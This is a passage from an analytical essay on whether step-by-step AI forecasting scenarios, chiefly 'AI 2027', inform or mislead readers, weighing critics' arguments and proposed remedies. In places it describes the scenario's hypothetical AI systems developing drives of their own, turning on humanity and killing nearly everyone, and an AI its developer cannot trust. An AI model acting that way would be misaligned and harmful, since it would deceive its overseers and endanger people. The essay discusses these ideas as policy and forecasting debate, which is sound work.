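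National polls are also too imprecise to detect the direct effect of a single scenario. Even if a million American adults read *AI 2027* and each raised their estimate of the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, the average across the country's roughly 270 million adults would rise by about 0.04 points, far less than the sampling error in an ordinary poll. A scenario could reach many more people through news coverage and politicians, but a poll can't separate that influence from the effect of everything else in the news.

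Real progress in AI is the hardest influence to control for, because it can raise people's estimates by itself and also makes scenarios more believable and more widely read.

To separate the two, researchers could randomly assign some members of a survey panel to read AI scenarios over several months and others to read plain arguments, and ask everyone the same questions throughout. News about AI would reach both groups, so a lasting difference between them would probably come from the assigned reading. Repeated readings would also let researchers look for habituation.

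## Arguments over whether step-by-step AI scenarios inform or mislead

Nobody has tested in a trial how the steps in an AI scenario affect readers, so the dispute over such scenarios rests mainly on argument. Most of the dispute concerns *AI 2027*. Some of its critics also worry about advanced AI but dislike how the scenario presents that worry.

### Making vague plans specific

Scenario writers' main defence is that having to say what happens next forces them to be specific. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, applies this argument to policy proposals. Many AI strategies, for example, call for the United States to "beat China" to AGI. The post borrows the blogger Gwern's question, "then what?" With a year's lead, the United States could sabotage Chinese projects, license the technology to China, or do nothing and enjoy the economic growth. Someone writing the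 scenario has to choose what the United States does, which the slogan leaves open.

The group caught one of its own mistakes this way. In a draft of its next scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. The writers then realised that neither country could reliably check the other's compliance, because much of the technology for doing so did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, and also changed their real-world policy priorities.

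A step-by-step scenario lets readers object to a particular step, which they cannot do with a general warning that AI may soon become very powerful. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* goes through the story month by month. Some of its complaints are small, such as a doubt that the White House could spot a problem, devise a plan, gather ten people and hold a vote within a month. Its main complaint is that although most scenes follow soberly from the one before, science-fiction technology enters at three or four places.

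A reviewer writing in *Inference Magazine* examined one such leap in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, in which superhuman coders make AI research five times as fast. The reviewer thinks AI companies are shorter of computing power for experiments than of programmers, and so expects research to become between 1.2 and 3 times as fast. Evidence can narrow a disagreement like this. If the AI Futures Project's November 2026 estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up is right, the bottom of the reviewer's range was too low even before anyone had announced a superhuman coder. The scenario's fivefold speed-up is still untested.

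Critics who make specific predictions can be wrong too. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt predicted that by the end of that year AI would not be meaningfully improving itself or substantially speeding up software projects. With a year to go, both predictions look wrong, at least inside the leading AI companies.

The AI Futures Project admits that concrete scenarios have drawbacks. Readers can't tell from a story which details matter, so they may argue about trivia. Writers can also become more confident just because they have written everything down. The group accepts that easily imagined events can seem more likely to both writers and readers.

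### Preparing without agreed odds

Sarma and colleagues at RAND defend scenarios because they want governments to prepare for AI futures as they would for a war over Taiwan, without waiting for agreement on how likely each one is. They add that plans for a harder case often produce tools that help in easier ones.

Planners can use a scenario without knowing its precise probability, but they have to agree on whether it is likely enough to justify a precaution. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if the scenario happened. It is worth buying at any probability above 1 percent, so officials who estimate 5 percent and 50 percent can agree to buy it, but one who estimates 0.1 percent can't. Planners also have to choose between many plausible disasters, which is hard without some idea of which are more likely. American officials planned for years around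 a Soviet first strike that some of them found hard to believe.

People can disagree about whether a scenario is likely and still agree on the need to prepare. Marcus, for example, thinks the chance of *AI 2027* coming true is indistinguishable from zero, but he "mostly" salutes its aim of frightening people into action and complains that the United States has done almost nothing in law about the risks of AI.

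Supporters also say that a story reaches people who would never read an abstract argument. *AI 2027* did find a large audience. But in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, suspects that the story is too much like science fiction to convince newcomers and of little practical use to people already in the field. Her interviewer found the novelistic style hard to keep reading, but conceded that a newcomer might find it compelling. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, also struggled to understand who such texts are for. Busy officials may get more from a one-page list of the main points, which the group recommends supplying with any scenario.

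### Authority from models and appendices

*AI 2027* came with charts, research appendices and a statement of its authors' credentials. Marcus objects that it reads like a thriller made to look like science. He considers the appendix on coding thoughtful, but says it shows at most that superhuman coding *could* arrive in 2027. Only one of the appendix's three forecasts put the chance of that at 50 percent or more. The darker ending also requires AI systems to develop drives of their own and turn on humanity, which a forecast about coding can't establish.

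The model behind the dates had a weakness that few readers would have noticed. It tracked the length of the tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long they take people. The authors gave roughly 40 percent weight to a version in which each doubling of that length takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

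4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

On this curve, AI can complete tasks of any length within four years, whether it starts with tasks of 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. Such a curve might still be a fair approximation for a year or two. But the date depended heavily on a choice the authors had defended only briefly, and a polished chart made it look more like a measurement. They accepted some of the technical criticism, revised the model, and awarded $500 to a critic who had found mistakes in it.

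Lifland did not fully trust the model either. According to Lifland and colleagues, the model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own was 2030 because he expected the model to contain errors and omissions. The appendices also included more of the uncertainty than the story. The *Inference Magazine* reviewer points out that Lifland's 80 percent range for how long AI would take to master one of the necessary skills ran from two weeks to 18 months. A story has to use one date from such a range. Someone who read only the story would therefore have found it more authoritative because of the appendices, without seeing the doubts they contained.

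By late 2026 the forecasts had held up better than many critics expected. In August Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Marcus had expected AI agents to spend years in a "just a demo" phase, which was far too pessimistic about the technology. The scenario's political forecasts were less accurate. The Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, and the largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

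The dates don't settle the argument about authority, because a weak model can give a roughly correct answer, and readers in April 2025 couldn't have known that it would. A flaw in the model also doesn't show that the danger is small.

### Coherence and smoothness

Huang's interviewer in Reboot learned in high-school debating to distrust causal chains. One team would argue that everybody would die if a law did not pass, the other that everybody would die if it did, and both had research to support every link. If students can build a coherent route to extinction from either decision, coherence is weak evidence that a scenario will happen.

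The AI Futures Project offers a partial answer by comparing a scenario to the blueprint that a building firm submits when bidding for a contract. A blueprint doesn't entitle the firm to the job, but a client should worry about a firm that can't produce one. By this standard, turning a plan into a plausible story is only a first test, but failing it is a reason to doubt the plan. The logic seems right, but a reader absorbed in a story may forget how little it proves.

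Max Harms, who wrote MIRI's essay, complains that the path in *AI 2027* is unrealistically smooth, but he recognises that this is hard to fix. Adding a particular war would make the story less probable, since that war is unlikely to happen. A writer therefore has to choose between a path that is too smooth and one full of surprises that will turn out to be wrong. Harms also doubts that one company would be clearly ahead, as OpenBrain is in the scenario, because the leading AI companies were close together and researchers moved between them. He still admires *AI 2027* and has told many people to read it.

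Huang's objection to the smoothness is more political. The story is mostly about a few large actors, such as "the US", "China" and the public, and humanity's fate depends on whether a committee of ten votes 6–4 or 4–6. Real institutions contain many people who can delay, leak, sue, strike or refuse. If a writer leaves out this resistance, readers overlook most of the people who could change the outcome.

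### Whether a race story feeds the race

Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasts of AGI can shape what they predict. An optimistic forecast attracts money and talent, which may speed up development, while a pessimistic one may slow it. Their example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. The industry adopted it as a target, and Gordon Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind its competitors if it missed the target.

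Companies want some of the earlier steps in *AI 2027*, especially AI that automates AI research, much as chip-makers wanted to fulfil Moore's Law. A story could therefore help to bring about its early steps even though nobody wants to fulfil a prophecy of human extinction.

Rivalry between countries could have the same effect. Suppose each of two governments will race only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to race. If both start at 45 percent and a popular story raises both estimates to 55, both will race, and the story will seem to have predicted correctly. Marcus has a similar fear, that a plot about conflict between the United States and China feeds the worst fears of hawks in both countries, who will then give more money and power to the companies racing fastest. He would prefer an international laboratory for AI safety, modelled on the physics centre CERN.

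When Huang raised the problem, Kokotajlo replied that his group did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not expect to influence events that much. They planned to publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, thinking these would make more sense once people understood where the world was heading. They also preferred a broad public conversation to persuading a few powerful people in private. Huang accepted some of this but thought Kokotajlo underrated his influence, and asked why the group had not waited to publish everything together. She had a point, since a vice-president apparently read the scenario within weeks and the recommendations took another 15 months to appear.

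A better defence is that the plot gives governments a reason not to race. In the race ending, neither country wins, because the AI systems kill nearly everybody in both. A government that believed this would join a race only if it thought its rival was much more than 50 percent likely to race. But officials might believe the first half of the story, in which a small lead brings enormous power, and dismiss the second as science fiction. The *Inference Magazine* reviewer doubts even the first half, and finds it unrealistic that American officials would be "jubilant" about a decisive lead, since both powers would fear upsetting the nuclear balance.

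There is little evidence that *AI 2027* sped up a race. Washington had long shared Vance's worry that China might not pause, and China had apparently still not merged its AI projects by August 2026. Small effects would be impossible to detect without a way to compare this world with one in which nobody wrote the story.

### Company hype

AI companies want investors to believe that very powerful AI is close. Marcus therefore calls texts such as *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that an outside group that tells stories well distracts people from the weaknesses of the companies' claims. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* complains more broadly that talk of AGI gives the technology "a veneer of inevitability". If some company is bound to build AGI, governments have an excuse to do nothing about the AI systems that already affect people's lives.

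The criticism that these scenarios are hype concerns their effect, so it can hold even if the writers are sincere. An investor can believe that AI will become enormously powerful, ignore the warning about extinction, and buy shares. But fear can also cost companies money. Citrini's memo about an AI-driven economic crisis seems to have contributed to a fall in share prices, and people who expect a catastrophe are likely to support rules that the companies dislike. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. A warning can also be true even if it helps a company's marketing, and a good deal of the rapid progress that was predicted had happened by late 2026.

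### When the dates move

A writer who gives a date risks being wrong in public. In MIRI's essay, Harms predicted that people would later think *AI 2027* had been too fast, and he wished it had included a more prominent warning about this. The "delayed" headlines of January 2026 showed that his prediction was largely right.

The longest argument about credibility is *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post that asks people worried about AI to reconsider their focus on doom if the world in 2028 feels basically as it did in mid-2025. The post compares warnings about AI to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise for ever without getting any higher, because the alarm keeps growing while the catastrophe is always a few years away. The author thinks years of trying to frighten people into action have left many of them exhausted, and notes that believers could explain away a missed date by saying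 the warning had worked.

Kokotajlo's forecasts did follow this pattern for a while. His median date for AGI was about three years away in early 2024 and about four years away at the end of 2025, but his timelines shortened in 2026. A commenter on the post also objected that 2028 is the wrong test, because most people who expect AGI fairly soon would have named a date in the 2030s.

Changing a forecast is not a fault in itself. A forecaster who knows the next revision will be later should make it now, so a good forecaster's dates should move earlier as well as later. The AI Futures Project made this point in April 2026, when it shortened its timelines under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" People who see only the headlines may still conclude that experts keep changing their minds.

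Marcus emphasised the dates, but the neurologist and blogger Steven Novella considers them minor. He suggests adding 20 years to the scenario and asks whether that makes anybody feel much better. This is a good answer for a reader deciding whether AI is dangerous, but a less good one for a government deciding what to do this year, because with 20 more years it could study the problem before acting.

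So far the group does not seem to have lost its standing with officials. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, eight months after the headlines about a delay. A harder test will come at the end of 2027. If nothing like superintelligence has arrived by then, far more people will remember the scenario's title than its median forecasts.

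### Whether the steps make catastrophe look inevitable

The normalisation charge, as critics apply it to AI, is that an orderly sequence makes catastrophe look inevitable and weakens people's will to prevent it. Huang comes closest to stating it in full. She told Reboot that the report reads as if a train were moving forward and nobody could stop it, and that a friend who works in AI safety had found it "really depressing". The charge needs four things to be true:

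1. Reading the sequence makes catastrophe seem more likely.
2. Readers go further and conclude that nobody can prevent it.
3. People who believe this do less to prevent it.
4. The orderly steps cause the change, and not just the subject or the news about AI.

Critics who distrust long causal chains should notice that this is one too.

The studies of short arguments, headlines and imagined events give some support to the first premise, though none of them used a step-by-step AI scenario.

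There is much less evidence for the second. Huang's friend felt discouraged, but that is one person, and feeling discouraged is different from feeling certain. Members of the Harvard audience raised their estimates of the risk and stayed interested in reducing it, but they had heard an argument rather than a scenario.

People also confuse two kinds of inevitability. Marcus and the AI Now Institute object mainly to the idea that *superintelligence* is inevitable, whereas the charge that scenarios normalise extreme outcomes is about *catastrophe*. The AI Futures Project seems to accept something close to the first idea. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the group's position on *AI 2040* as the view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. A reader who accepts this may work harder to make superintelligence safe but give up on a permanent ban. Whether that counts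 as a weaker will to act depends on whether the critic wants safer superintelligence or a ban.

The evidence on the third premise is mixed. One study after *The Day After* found less confidence about preventing nuclear war but stronger intentions to act. In the public record on AI, alarm and action appear together. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that dire warnings from a researcher resigning from Anthropic had "jolted awake" some lawmakers while senators from both parties were preparing an AI safety bill. IFP, an American think tank, notes that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. These employees presumably hear far more about AI catastrophe than most people do, yet they had not concluded that it was too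 late.

Such examples can't rule out the charge, because people who have given up don't sign letters or draft bills. But they are evidence against the idea that talk of catastrophe generally produces resignation. The fourth premise has no direct evidence, because Field's experiment with AI experts was too small to provide any.

### Proposed remedies

The most common proposal is to publish several scenarios. The Government Office for Science offers its five futures for testing assumptions and developing policies that would work in any of them. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, also has five, ranging from a new "AI winter" of stalled progress to an intelligence explosion. Its full narratives include year-by-year storylines with several possible endings. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends the same approach to people working on existential risk, on the grounds that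 neither experts nor forecasting methods can reliably predict AI.

A set of scenarios makes it harder to mistake one future for the only one. But readers shown five futures may assume that each has about a 20 percent chance, or may overestimate the likelihood of all five, as Tetlock's experts did with their branching scenarios. Sets also suit officials who have time to compare policies, but five balanced reports seem unlikely to draw the audience that one frightening story did.

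If a scenario gave a probability at each branch point, readers could see how sure its authors are of each step. The AI Futures Project considers this awkward in a narrative, giving the example "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI", and prefers footnotes and expandable boxes. That is a fair stylistic objection, but many readers skip footnotes. The larger risk is that readers will multiply the probabilities, get a small figure for the whole path, and forget that other paths may lead to the same disaster. Authors should therefore also give their total probability for the ending. They should display it prominently, because in the flea-bite experiment small separate figures reassured people even when the correct total was also given.

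A third remedy is to mark the points where somebody could intervene. Huang's interviewer wanted *AI 2027* to identify its tipping points and what a government or company could have done at each. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a forecast giving an event a 20 percent chance doesn't help an official much unless the official also knows how a particular decision would change that chance. They also propose triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects without help, or automating more than half of AI research.

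Scenario authors would have to know which interventions work, and a scenario can show that some don't. The AI Futures Project imagines adding to the *AI 2027* story a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. The group argues that the threat of a lawsuit would change little by the time OpenBrain has to choose between an AI it can't trust and losing its lead to China. Someone more worried about criminals misusing AI might reasonably disagree, because courts would still exist to enforce the law afterwards.

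The last proposal is to write scenarios of success. *Consider chilling out in 2028* argues that people need something to aim for as well as something to avoid, and compares this to giving a toddler a colourful whisk in exchange for a toxic marker. *AI 2040* is the fullest attempt so far. One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, praises the plan's detail but objects that it seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI much as the AI safety community does. The reader adds that the plan doesn't consider that the government might take over the AI companies.

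A hopeful ending could backfire if readers find it implausible. Harms thought the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* contained "wildly optimistic miracles", though he approves of exercises in hope if authors label them clearly. A reader who decides that only a miracle could save humanity may finish the hopeful version more fatalistic. The letters from 2050 may have had a similar effect on parents' hopes for the good future.

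Scenario writers can most directly answer the criticism that their stories make catastrophe seem inevitable by marking the points where someone could intervene. They could add these notes to an existing story without rewriting it. To test the effect, researchers could give one group *AI 2027* as it stands and another the same text with notes on who could have acted at each turn, then ask both groups how likely the catastrophe is and whether people could still prevent it.
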